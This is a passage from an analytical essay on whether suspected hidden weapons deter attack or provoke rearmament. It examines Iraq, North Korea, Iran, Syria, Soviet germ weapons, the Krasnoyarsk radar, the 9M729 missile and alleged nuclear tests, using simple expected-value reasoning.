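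But Saddam told Piro that the inspectors would have shown the Iranians where to strike. A fear that Iran would learn about Iraq's real defences would make sense even if Iran was sure that Iraq had no forbidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman describe this problem, in which a state with no breach to hide keeps inspectors out because an enemy could use what they learn. *Regime Strategic Intent* records Saddam making the same point with an analogy about a warrior who disables his opponent's whole arm by striking the wrist.

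The most direct evidence for deterrence by doubt comes from a study of the Iraqi leadership by Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray, extracted in The New Zealand Herald. By their account, Saddam tried to convince one audience that the weapons were gone and another that he still had them. At a meeting of the Revolutionary Command Council, he said that Iraq had none. But he flatly rejected a suggestion that Iraq should remove all doubt, because doing so might encourage an attack by Israel; this account does not mention Iran.

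Both this story and a similar one in *Regime Strategic Intent*, that Saddam concealed his deception to avoid appearing weak, come from Ali Hassan al-Majid, Saddam's cousin, known as "Chemical Ali" for his gas attacks on the Kurds. Duelfer's team singled him out as a prisoner who talked colourfully and at length but never gave them substantial information. He might still have been telling the truth about this meeting, but his account is weak evidence for such a famous theory.

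Helfont rejects the theory. Scholars have found no trace of such a strategy in millions of pages of Iraqi records. The Iraqi general who coined the phrase "deterrence by doubt" later withdrew it, saying that Western press reports had influenced him and that Saddam "never signaled the existence of WMD". In the late 1990s Saddam told a closed meeting of the leadership, "We have nothing; not even one screw."

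The lack of documents would mean little if Saddam had kept his plans to himself, and Duelfer's team thought it would have been out of character for him to share such a plan beyond a few close associates. But his government recorded its meetings almost obsessively, and on one tape from January 1991 he asks for germ warheads that could hit Saudi and Israeli cities. Suppose a historian initially puts the chance that the strategy was real at 50%, and the chance that a real one would have left no trace at 40%. Finding no trace should lower the first estimate to about 29%, which is a substantial drop but does not rule the strategy out.

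### Bodyguards and disobedient subordinates

The political scientist Gregory Koblentz, whose work Helfont summarises, thinks Saddam was protecting himself from a coup. The Special Security Organization spied on Iraq's other spies and kept the ruling party in line. Saddam trusted it most, so he also put it in charge of hiding weapons after the 1991 war. When the inspectors later investigated how Iraq had deceived them, they were investigating the people who kept him in power. He had reason to think that whatever they found would reach American intelligence, which was trying to overthrow him.

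Analysts in Washington took Saddam Hussein's refusal as a sign that he was hiding weapons. According to the National Security Archive, a secret CIA review of January 2006 criticised the agency's analysts for not looking at events from the standpoint of "a paranoid dictatorship".

Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, offers another explanation. Each time Iraq admitted to something, it proved that it had lied before and made the sanctions less likely to end, but denying everything kept them in place too. Saddam told his advisers the choice was "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and he eventually chose the second.

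She adds that he had trouble controlling the people meant to carry out his policy. Different parts of the government said and did contradictory things, and even attempts to comply could look like cheating. In 2002 the United States intercepted one Republican Guard commander telling another to remove the words "nerve agents" from wireless instructions. Iraq was trying to clear out what was left of a defunct programme to comply with the UN. Colin Powell, by then secretary of state, presented the message to the Security Council in February 2003 as evidence of concealment. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts* recounts this error.

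More than one of these explanations can be true, but they imply different behaviour. If Saddam wanted his enemies to suspect hidden weapons, he should have dropped some hints, but Iraq spent a decade denying that it had any. If he was protecting his bodyguards, he should have resisted most when inspectors came near the palaces and security services, and several of the worst confrontations between 1996 and 1998 were over sites like these. Woods and colleagues also report that his biggest fear was an internal revolt.

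Saddam probably feared a coup, didn't want Iran to see his weaknesses, and was willing to live with whatever his enemies concluded about his weapons. He also thought an American invasion was very unlikely, so leaving them in doubt must have seemed low-risk.

### Did doubt deter Iran?

Saddam could have deterred Iran without meaning to. Iran did not invade Iraq between 1991 and 2003, and its leaders had good reason to fear Iraqi gas. If they suspected that Iraq still had some, that suspicion might have restrained them.

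But Iran may not have needed deterring. No Iraqi decision-maker whom Duelfer's team interviewed thought that Iran posed an imminent threat in those years. Iraqi officials pointed to the Iranian army's poor readiness and morale, and expected to spot preparations for a big invasion in time. Some thought that foreign powers would stop an Iranian advance. They also believed that their border forces could survive the first two waves of an invasion without special weapons. Iran had just fought an eight-year war that ended roughly where it began, and its gain from attacking again (G in the inequality) was probably very low.

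Iran did attack on a smaller scale. In April 2001 it fired more than 60 missiles at a base in Iraq belonging to the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an armed Iranian opposition group, after smaller strikes in 1994 and 1999. Doubt about Iraq's weapons did not prevent these attacks. But Tehran could be fairly sure that Saddam wouldn't use nerve gas in response to strikes on a foreign group he was sheltering, so we can infer little from them about whether he would have used it against an invading army.

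Doubt about Iraq's weapons also gave Iran a reason to arm itself. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had worked on a nuclear weapon until the autumn of 2003 and then stopped. Saddam had fallen by then, which removed one of Iran's main reasons for wanting a bomb. But Iran also had American troops on its borders and inspectors examining its newly exposed enrichment plant, so the timing doesn't prove that fear of Iraq drove the programme.

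### The invasion of 2003

American leaders were nearly certain that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and they invaded anyway. Their troops brought protective suits, and a weapon that a prepared army can survive has a low L. The threat the leaders talked about most, an Iraqi nuclear bomb, was still in the future. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, warned in September 2002 against waiting for a smoking gun that might be a mushroom cloud. This is the case of the distant power in the example above. Debs and Monteiro explain the war the same way, as an attempt to prevent a suspected nuclear programme from shifting the balance of power.

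Scholars disagree about whether suspicion was the real reason for the invasion. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq* (Stieb 2023) divides them into two schools. Melvyn Leffler and others argue that after the September 2001 attacks the Bush administration sincerely wanted to protect the country from a threat it could no longer tolerate. Ahsan Butt and others argue that it wanted to preserve American dominance and used the suspected weapons as a pretext. If Butt is right, Iraq is weaker evidence of how governments respond to suspicion, because the United States might have invaded even if Saddam had convincingly shown that Iraq was disarmed.

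Late in 2002 Saddam tried to show that Iraq had disarmed. He readmitted inspectors in November, and by early 2003 he had agreed to flights by American U-2 spy planes and was destroying missiles the inspectors objected to. The inspectors, led by Hans Blix, found only a small number of empty chemical munitions. But Iraq had lied so often that its cooperation was weak evidence of innocence. If a guilty Iraq facing invasion would have been almost as likely to cooperate as an innocent one, then by Bayes' rule the cooperation should hardly have changed anyone's mind. The United States attacked on 20 March.

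### North Korea's one or two bombs

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors verify its nuclear material until 1992. It declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all at one time. The inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times and must have more. When the inspectors asked to see two waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision in June. By then American intelligence estimated that there was about an even chance that North Korea already had one or two bombs.

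The crisis became acute in May 1994, when North Korea began unloading about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon in a way that made it impossible for inspectors to work out how much plutonium it had taken earlier. The rods held enough plutonium for several more bombs. The Clinton administration prepared to ask the UN for sanctions, which North Korea said would mean war, and the Pentagon drew up plans to bomb Yongbyon. In June former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and came back with a North Korean offer to freeze the programme. Under the Agreed Framework that October, North Korea stopped its plutonium work in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two modern reactors.

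North Korea is the strongest example of deterrence by doubt, since the United States thought there was a 50% chance that it had a bomb and did not attack. But North Korea also had hundreds of long-range guns and rocket launchers near the border, and Seoul is only about 50 kilometres away. In May 1994 military commanders told President Clinton that a conventional war might kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean soldiers in its first three months.

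To compare the two threats, suppose that destroying Yongbyon was worth 30 to the United States, and that there was a 50% chance North Korea would respond with a full-scale war, with a loss of 100. The expected loss is 50, so the United States doesn't strike. Now suppose that North Korea had no artillery, only a suspected bomb with a 50% chance of existing. If the bomb existed, we can guess there was a 10% chance that North Korea would be able and willing to deliver it to a city, for a loss of 200. The expected loss is then only 10, so the United States strikes. For the suspected bomb to deter an attack by itself, the chance of delivery would have to be above 30%, which seems too high for an untested device with no missile to carry it.

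The suspicion was also the reason for planning a strike, since the target was the nuclear programme at Yongbyon.

A second suspicion ended the agreement. In October 2002 James Kelly, a US assistant secretary of state, told officials in Pyongyang that Washington knew they were secretly enriching uranium. The Americans said the North Koreans admitted it, but North Korea denied making any such admission. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, and in January 2003 it again announced that it was leaving the NPT. It then extracted the plutonium from the 8,000 rods, which had sat under seal for eight years. American officials later became less confident about how far the enrichment had progressed, though North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker a modern enrichment plant in 2010.

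In April 2003, two weeks after Baghdad fell, a North Korean official named Li Gun took Kelly aside and told him that his country had at least one nuclear weapon. "Now what are you going to do about it?" he asked, according to the *Los Angeles Times*, and promised to prove it soon. The claim proved little by itself. A year and a half later, Adelman pointed out that nobody had seen any proof and wondered whether Kim Jong Il was another nuclear bluffer, although he doubted it. On 9 October 2006 North Korea tested a device. The yield was low, at less than a kiloton, but the test ended the argument about whether the country had a bomb.

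So the United States invaded a country that denied having weapons and negotiated with one that claimed to have them. Other governments surely noticed. An Indian general had already drawn the lesson after the 1991 war: "Never fight the Americans without nuclear weapons" (quoted in Garamone). But North Korea would probably have been safe from invasion in 2003 even without a bomb, because it still had its artillery, China next door, and an enemy whose army was busy in Iraq.

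### Iran's missing uranium

Iran has never claimed to have a bomb. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, most of the way to the 90% that weapons designers prefer. By the IAEA's rule of thumb, that is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors knew this figure well because they could visit the enrichment plants, but they knew much less about other parts of the programme. Iran had not explained uranium traces at several places it had never declared as nuclear sites, and inspectors lost track of how many centrifuges it was making after it removed monitoring cameras in 2022.

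On 12 June the IAEA's governors found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, and the next day Israel attacked. The United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later.

In March the American intelligence agencies had said publicly that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Israel's government disagreed about how close Iran was, but neither government behaved as if it expected nuclear retaliation. Iran's uranium gave them a reason to attack but little reason to fear such retaliation, so it raised G in the inequality and left p close to zero.

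For years Iran also had a rough equivalent of North Korea's artillery. Its ally in Lebanon, Hezbollah, had well over 100,000 rockets and missiles pointed at Israel, and Israeli planners had to consider them when they thought about striking Iran. In 2024 Israel destroyed much of that arsenal and killed most of Hezbollah's leaders. When Israel attacked Iran in 2025, Hezbollah stayed out. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel and killed about 30 people. Iran had more enriched uranium than ever when the attack began, but the known threat that had probably provided most of its deterrence was largely gone.

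The strikes then created much more doubt. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July, and inspectors could not visit the bombed enrichment sites. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, believed that most of the highly enriched uranium was still at those sites, largely at Isfahan. But in November 2025 the IAEA reported that it had been unable to verify the stock for five months. The uranium is a gas in small canisters, and a few vehicles could carry all of it.

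Iranian officials also accused the agency of helping Israel choose its targets, which Grossi denied. Saddam had told the FBI that he kept inspectors away for much the same reason, fearing that they would help an enemy choose targets.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, when they could no longer locate its uranium. If doubt alone protected a state, Iran should have been safer then than in the spring of 2025, when everyone knew where the uranium was. The war is not a clean test, because both countries had largely separate quarrels with Iran over its missiles and allies. The missing uranium was also not yet a weapon, since Iran would still need to enrich it further, turn it into metal and build a working device. An attacker that has bombed a programme once and lost track of what was left may well decide to attack again before its rival can finish a bomb.

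The same gap could become more useful to Iran with time. If nobody checks the stock for several years, other governments may suspect that Iran has a few finished bombs, and that suspicion would raise p as well as G. Leaving the NPT, which members of parliament were debating in November 2026, would end Iran's obligation to let inspectors look for the uranium. But in the years before that suspicion formed, Iran's rivals would have strong reasons to attack and little to fear from doing so.

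### Syria's secret reactor

Syria avoided suspicion almost completely. In the early 2000s it began building a reactor with North Korean help in the desert near Deir ez-Zor, inside a plain square building that looked like a warehouse from above. Syria belonged to the NPT but did not tell the IAEA about the reactor, which resembled the one at Yongbyon and would have been well suited to making plutonium.

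In early 2007 Israeli intelligence obtained photographs from inside the Syrian reactor building and showed them to the Americans. President George W. Bush declined to bomb the reactor, partly because the CIA had seen no plant for separating plutonium and had low confidence that there was a weapons programme. Israel bombed it on 6 September. It struck before Syria had started the reactor up, to avoid spreading radioactive material along the Euphrates.

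Hardly anyone outside the two governments and their partners knew the reactor existed, so it could not have deterred anybody. The people who did know had photographs of an unfinished building, and they were almost certain both that Syria was cheating and that it had no bomb. An attacker has the most to gain and the least to lose in that situation.

Syria did have chemical weapons and missiles that could reach Israeli cities. It did not admit this, but Israel had assumed it for years. This doubt, or something closer to opacity, failed to prevent a limited strike, presumably because Israel didn't expect President Bashar al-Assad to risk his regime over one building. Israel kept quiet about the raid to make it easier for him not to retaliate, and did not officially admit to it until 2018. Assad denied that there had been a reactor, had the ruins cleared and put up another building on the site.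 He could hardly demand sympathy for losing a reactor he had no right to own. Secrecy had left Syria without a deterrent before the attack and made it harder to retaliate afterwards.

### Comparing the cases

The table compares the cases on the conditions under which an unproved breach could deter. "Target hidden" means the suspected state left nothing exposed to preventive attack.

| | Iraq, 1991 | Iraq, 2003 | North Korea, 1994 | Iran, 2025 | Syria, 2007 |
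|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What rivals suspected | A nuclear device | Chemical and biological weapons, a future bomb | One or two bombs | A future bomb | A reactor |
| Belief in a finished weapon widespread | No | Yes, except for a bomb | Yes, at about even odds | No | No |
| Belief reached the leaders | Yes, as a fear | Yes | Yes | No finished bomb to report | No finished bomb to report |
| Weapon terrible enough | Yes | Not against prepared troops | Yes | Yes, once built | Yes, once built |
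| Weapon usable and likely to survive | Doubtful | Partly | Doubtful | No | No |
| Target hidden | No | No, the target was the government | No | No | No |
| Proof too weak for sanctions | Already under sanctions | Already under sanctions | Yes, only threats | Already under sanctions | Yes |
| Looked content with the status quo | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Attacked | Yes, but not overthrown | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

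North Korea meets more of the conditions than most of the others, and it is the only one that nobody attacked. This fits the conditions, but the artillery aimed at Seoul, which was a known threat in 1994, could also explain it.

The choice of cases is also biased, because these cases are famous for an attack or a near attack. If a government once decided against attacking a rival because its suspected arsenal made the risk too high, outsiders may never have heard about it. Five crises can show that doubt often fails to protect a state, but not how often it works.

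Records of leaders' decisions could settle more about whether suspicion prevents attack than further study of the weapons could. Historians have the tapes and files of Iraq, which supposedly bluffed, because the United States captured them. They still need Iranian records, such as minutes of the Supreme National Security Council from the 1990s. Suspicion deterred Iran if its leaders discussed invading Iraq and someone argued against it because Saddam might have kept poison gas, but not if nobody ever proposed an invasion.

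For North Korea, the useful records would be the options papers and meeting notes from Washington in the spring of 1994. A researcher could check whether officials who opposed a strike mentioned the suspected bomb or only the artillery, and whether their advice changed when the intelligence estimate did. Notes from the time would be much better evidence than memoirs, because officials wrote their memoirs knowing that the crisis had ended without a war.

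## Does suspicion restrain a rival's weapons? Germ weapons, missiles and nuclear tests

A government that suspects a rival of cheating on a treaty may see no point in cheating too, because the rival probably has the same weapons already, or it may decide that complying is foolish, because the rival is getting ahead.

A government that suspects its rival of breaching a treaty may comply or cheat, depending on what it wants. Suppose cheating costs 12, counting the money and the risk of exposure, and that neither side gains an advantage if both cheat. An ambitious government would gain 20 from being the only one with the weapon and lose 5 if only its rival had it. It cheats if it thinks there is less than a 53% chance that its rival is cheating, and otherwise complies. A fearful government would gain 5 from being the only one with the weapon and lose 30 if only its rival had it. It cheats if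 it thinks the chance that its rival is cheating is more than 28%, and otherwise complies. A suspicion of 60% would therefore restrain the ambitious government and lead the fearful one to cheat.

Governments that break treaties nearly always say they feared falling behind, whatever their real reasons. We can learn more about those reasons from what they believed at the time and how they reacted when the evidence changed.

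### The Soviet germ weapons programme

The Soviet Union began working on germ weapons in about 1928, and its leaders greatly expanded the programme just as other governments were agreeing to give such weapons up. President Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975. According to CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, the Soviet Central Committee approved the expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the convention. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, can date the decision only to between 1969 and 1971 because the documents are still secret.

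Raymond Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg wrote the standard history of the Soviet biological weapons programme, drawing on interviews with about a dozen former weapons scientists. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' review of the book, describes the programme as by far the largest and most sophisticated any country has run. Much of it operated under the cover of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that answered to the Ministry of Defence.

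The Soviet Union had once tried to get some deterrence from germ weapons. In February 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov, who ran the armed forces, said in a speech that his country still kept to the 1925 ban on using poison gas and germs, but was "fully prepared" to use them against an enemy who used them first. According to Zilinskas, the Kremlin's civilian leaders thought this a gross indiscretion because they wanted the world to believe that only capitalist countries had such weapons. After 1975 a Soviet minister could not have made the same speech without admitting a breach.

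The Soviet Union classified its germ programme more highly than its nuclear weapons. Between 1990 and 1993 American researchers interviewed senior Soviet planners at length about the wars they had prepared for, but the word "biological" does not appear in the two resulting volumes.

Zilinskas concludes that Moscow gave up any deterrence it could have gained by having germ weapons openly, and kept the chance to surprise an enemy. Former scientists, none of whom had the clearance to know, guessed that the General Staff wanted the weapons for use against survivors of a nuclear war with the United States, or against China's much larger population. If they were right, the weapons were a secret capability, most useful against an enemy that had prepared no defences.

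For most of the 1970s American officials had little reason for suspicion, as the intelligence was meagre and often dubious, according to Leitenberg and Zilinskas. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The Reagan administration later openly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention. It spent much more on defences against germ weapons but did not resume making them.

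So the United States suspected a serious breach and kept complying, but probably not because it feared hidden Soviet germ weapons. When Nixon gave up germ weapons, his intelligence agencies thought the Soviets probably had some. He gave them up because his officials saw little military use for them in a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. In the terms of the example, the United States would have lost little by being the only one without the weapon, so even a strong suspicion gave it no reason to cheat.

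Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Soviet leaders rejected the protests that followed, and internal documents in the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show them debating how to maintain the cover-up. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992. After Vladimir Putin succeeded him, Russian officials withdrew the admission and now say the Soviet Union did only defensive research.

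### The American deception

Soviet officials talked much more about American cheating than American officials did about Soviet cheating. All the former germ weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended briefings at which the KGB told them that the United States was secretly developing germ weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some thought this was a crude appeal to patriotism.

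The United States had encouraged the belief. In the late 1960s the US Army and the FBI together fed the Soviets false information about American germ weapons, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Mysteries of the Soviet biological weapons program* (2012). One channel was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence (GRU) officer secretly working for the Americans. The stories implied that the United States had a hidden programme that would outlast the official one. The purpose was probably to make the Soviets waste money, as in Mahnken's cases of disclosure meant to provoke a response.

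Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the operation "a horrendous mistake". They think it may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes a stronger claim from their book, that the deception may have led to the massive expansion of one of the Soviet weapons projects.

We have good evidence that the deception took place, that the Soviet programme grew enormously soon afterwards, and that its staff heard the Americans were cheating. We can only infer that the deception caused any of the growth. Nobody outside Russia has seen the papers in which Soviet leaders made the decision, and Zilinskas did not include the deception among the six factors behind it that he listed in 2016.

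His list does include influential scientists' claims that the United States was doing similar work, but some of them had their own reasons for saying so. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted to modernise Soviet biology. People who knew him recall him saying that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though the quotation may be apocryphal. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military side, had to answer officers who saw no use for germ weapons when the nuclear arsenal was growing. The GRU often exaggerated American strength, which helped the armed forces win money for new weapons. The claim that the Americans were cheating was useful to all of them, whether or not they believed it.

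Some Soviet leaders probably knew that the Americans had closed their germ weapons programme. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the KGB and GRU must have seen raw intelligence showing this. If the Politburo knew too, the Soviet Union was closer to the ambitious government in the example, which cheats because it expects its rival to be honest.

Evidence of American compliance did little to persuade those who suspected cheating. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured a former germ weapons site that the Americans were converting to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. Advocates of the Soviet programme could say that the Americans had moved the work to universities and private companies. The closure of the old laboratories proved little, because a country that was cheating would have closed them too.

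The deception would have mattered most if Soviet leaders had been close to trusting the Americans. If it raised their suspicion from 20% to 50%, it pushed a fearful government past the 28% threshold. But Soviet leaders tended to assume that others did what they would do themselves, which suggests that their suspicion was already higher, perhaps 70%. In that case, raising it to 90% could have affected only how much they built. An American official who planted the story could not have known which was true, and the United States gained nothing from the risk, because it had no hidden germ weapons that could deter anyone.

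### A radar too big to hide

While the germ programme stayed hidden, the Soviet Union was building the forbidden radar near Krasnoyarsk, which American satellites could hardly miss. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let each superpower defend only small areas against missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward, because a big radar deep inside the country could also help guide interceptors. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast across Siberia.

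Moscow said that the radar would track spacecraft, which the treaty permitted. In September 1987 Moscow let three members of the US Congress and several experts visit the station, and they left doubting that it could direct a missile defence. In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station was an open violation of the treaty. The builders had apparently chosen the site to save money, since covering the same gap in radar coverage from the northern coast would have meant building on permafrost.

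The breach was real, but the worst American suspicion, that the Soviets were preparing a breakout to a nationwide missile defence, was probably wrong. President Reagan announced the United States' own missile defence effort in March 1983, a few months before the satellites found the radar, so the suspicion can't explain why that effort began. The radar did become an argument for it. In 1985 the administration adopted a looser reading of the treaty that would have allowed more testing of new defences, and supporters of that reading pointed to Soviet violations. Congress refused to pay for tests that broke the traditional reading, and the United States stayed within it.

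The Soviet Union tried to bargain with the breach. It accused the United States of violating the same treaty by modernising radars in Greenland and England, and in 1985 offered to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if the Americans stopped modernising theirs. Washington refused, and the Soviets eventually tore down the Krasnoyarsk radar and got little in return. A violator can only bargain with a breach that its rival knows about, so the Soviets could not use the germ programme in this way.

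### The missile that Russia said was legal

Russia could hide its 9M729 cruise missile in a shed, but engineers can't develop a missile without flying it. The INF Treaty's limits began at a range of 500 kilometres, but a country could test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from land, at any range, if it used a fixed launcher. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, described how he thought Russia had exploited this exception. It flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile one. Each test could pass as legal, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

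The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the Americans had to rely on their own intelligence. Russia was testing the missile by about 2008. By the end of 2011, American officials seriously doubted that it complied with the treaty. They raised the issue with Moscow in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014. By early 2017 they believed that Russia had deployed the missile.

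For years American officials would not say which missile they meant, and Moscow complained that it couldn't answer such a vague charge. Giving details might have shown the Russians how the Americans had found out. A White House official finally named the 9M729 in late 2017. A year later the Netherlands said its own intelligence confirmed the American finding, and in December 2018 all NATO governments backed it.

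Russia replied that the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it showed foreign officers and journalists a launcher and a closed canister, which did not show how far the missile could fly. Russia also made accusations of its own, mainly that American launchers in Romania, built for missile interceptors, could also fire banned cruise missiles.

Russia developed and deployed the missile while denying the breach, and the treaty kept American missiles of the same type out of Europe and Asia. The 9M729 can't have added much to deterrence in those years, because Russia could not threaten anyone with a range it said the missile didn't have. It had no need to, because the treaty did not cover missiles at sea, and in 2015 Russian warships fired cruise missiles from the Caspian Sea at targets in Syria, about 1,500 kilometres away.

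Waiting also gave the United States time to persuade its allies that Russia was to blame, and protected its intelligence sources. In 2017 the United States began research on its own ground-launched missile. The treaty permitted such research as long as nobody flew one. On 18 August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile to a range of more than 500 kilometres.

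In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that Russian violations had created "an intolerable disadvantage" and that American missiles of this range were near deployment (DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He also quoted Iklé on the consequences of violations. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), the United States has already taken launchers that the treaty would have banned to exercises in the Philippines and Japan, and Russia has warned that it would respond if they stayed in Japan. Russia gained a head start of several years but now faces missiles that the treaty had kept away.

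Neither government seems to have acted mainly out of fear of the other's cheating, although these events look like suspicion leading to rearmament. Russian officials had talked about leaving the treaty since at least 2005, because China, Iran and other countries near Russia were free to build such missiles. When President Trump announced in October 2018 that he would withdraw, he also complained that the treaty did not bind China. The American suspicion was apparently correct. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said Russia had been firing the 9M729 at their country and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres.

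### Tests too small to identify

Proof is even harder to find for small nuclear tests. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty allows scientists to compress bomb material with ordinary explosives as long as no self-sustaining chain reaction starts. An experiment that barely starts one breaks the treaty, but may release no more energy than two kilograms of TNT, according to an analysis from Stanford's Hoover Institution. The treaty's monitoring network can reliably identify explosions of about 500 tonnes, 250,000 times larger.

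American charges against Russia have concerned experiments near that line. In May 2019 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard. The State Department then wrote that Russia had "probably" conducted nuclear weapons-related tests between 1995 and 2018. A year later it wrote that Russia had done experiments that "have created nuclear yield", which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* describes as a partial retreat from the earlier claims. The Biden administration repeated the charge in 2021. China's activities raised "concerns" in 2019, but the State Department did not call them a violation.

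For more than six years, the United States suspected Russia of nuclear testing without testing any devices itself. It had the least to gain from tests because it had exploded 1,030 nuclear devices before it stopped in 1992, against 715 for the Soviet Union and 45 for China, and had built elaborate laboratories to check its warheads without explosions. As when it suspected the Soviet Union of having germ weapons, it would have lost little by being the only country to comply.

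Then on 30 October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. It wasn't clear what he meant. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing* (2025) reported that three days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests would be "non-critical explosions". Such tests would not break the ban.

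DiNanno gave a different explanation in his Geneva speech on 6 February 2026, saying that the president had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that produced nuclear yield. He also said that China had conducted "nuclear explosive tests", including one on 22 June 2020, and had hidden them by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking the ban.

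China called the charge groundless and said that Washington was inventing a pretext for its own tests. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published an interview in which its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, pointed out that the test-ban organisation had detected nothing resembling a nuclear weapon test. Russia also denied testing. TASS, its state news agency, wrote that the organisation had confirmed Russia's compliance after the accusations of 2019. This claim overstates what a monitoring network can do, because the network could not have detected an explosion of a few kilograms.

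On 17 February Robert Floyd, the head of the organisation, said its network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, on the day in question. Both were far below 500 tonnes, and he concluded that "with this data alone, it is not possible to assess the cause" (CTBTO 2026). Their estimated positions are about 60 kilometres apart, whereas Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, had described a single explosion. Location errors for events this small could explain some of that distance.

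Yeaw estimated the explosion at ten tons if China had not muffled it. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences that found that muffling an explosion in rock, the material at China's test site, might reduce its apparent size by a factor of 20 to 40. A test of 200 to 400 tons could therefore have looked like one of ten tons, which fits DiNanno's remark that China had prepared for tests "in the hundreds of tons". But the signal also fits a small earthquake. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found that the waves looked somewhat like those of an explosion, but warned that earthquakes can look similar when a single good station supplies most of the data. It could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

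DiNanno may have had better evidence from intelligence that he couldn't publish. But the order of events counts against the claim that suspicion drove the decision to test. The State Department's report of April 2025 found no new problems with any country's testing moratorium, the president ordered tests in October, and the public charge against China came in February, about an event nearly six years old. American officials have argued for testing on grounds of equality, and the Hoover Institution analysis notes that none has argued that the United States needs to test for technical reasons.

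Unproved charges matter more when governments make their restraint depend on what others do. Putin has said that Russia will keep to the ban until another country tests, and in November 2025 he told officials to draw up proposals for possible test preparations. The Arms Control Association's *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* cites an internal planning document that shows the American nuclear weapons agency aims to carry out the president's order before the end of 2028. If the June 2020 event was an earthquake, an American test at the same yield would be a response to a test that never happened, and it could lead Russia and China to test.

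If China did test, the test itself deterred nobody, because China deliberately muffled the explosion. It could only help Chinese engineers design or check warheads, which might make their weapons more frightening later.

### Better evidence about hidden tests

The treaty would let inspectors visit a suspected site, but only once it is in force. In the meantime, the organisation keeps holding practice inspections. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in one in Namibia in November 2026, according to *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026), an interview with Floyd in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Nuclear Testing*, point out that the June 2020 event would be harder to investigate now because of the time that has passed.

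Future tests should be easier to catch, partly because of the tunnel explosion that the American nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, carried out in Nevada on 30 September (NNSA 2026). In 2023 the agency offered to work out an arrangement for countries to bring radiation detectors to each other's permitted experiments to check whether a chain reaction had started. In October, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing China for mutual visits to nuclear sites. China may refuse even if it has nothing to hide because, as Coe and Vaynman argue, inspectors learn things that would be useful in a war. A detector that gives only a yes or no answer would reveal less than a tour.

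### Restraint, licence and pretext

The four disputes began with very different amounts of visible evidence.

| | Soviet germ weapons | Krasnoyarsk radar | 9M729 missile | Alleged nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could outsiders see it? | Hardly | Yes | Only the flight tests | Perhaps a faint tremor |
| First public US accusation | 1980 | Soon after 1983 | 2014 | 2019 (Russia), 2026 (China) |
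| Did the accused admit it? | Yes, in 1992, then withdrew the admission | Yes, in 1989 | No | No |
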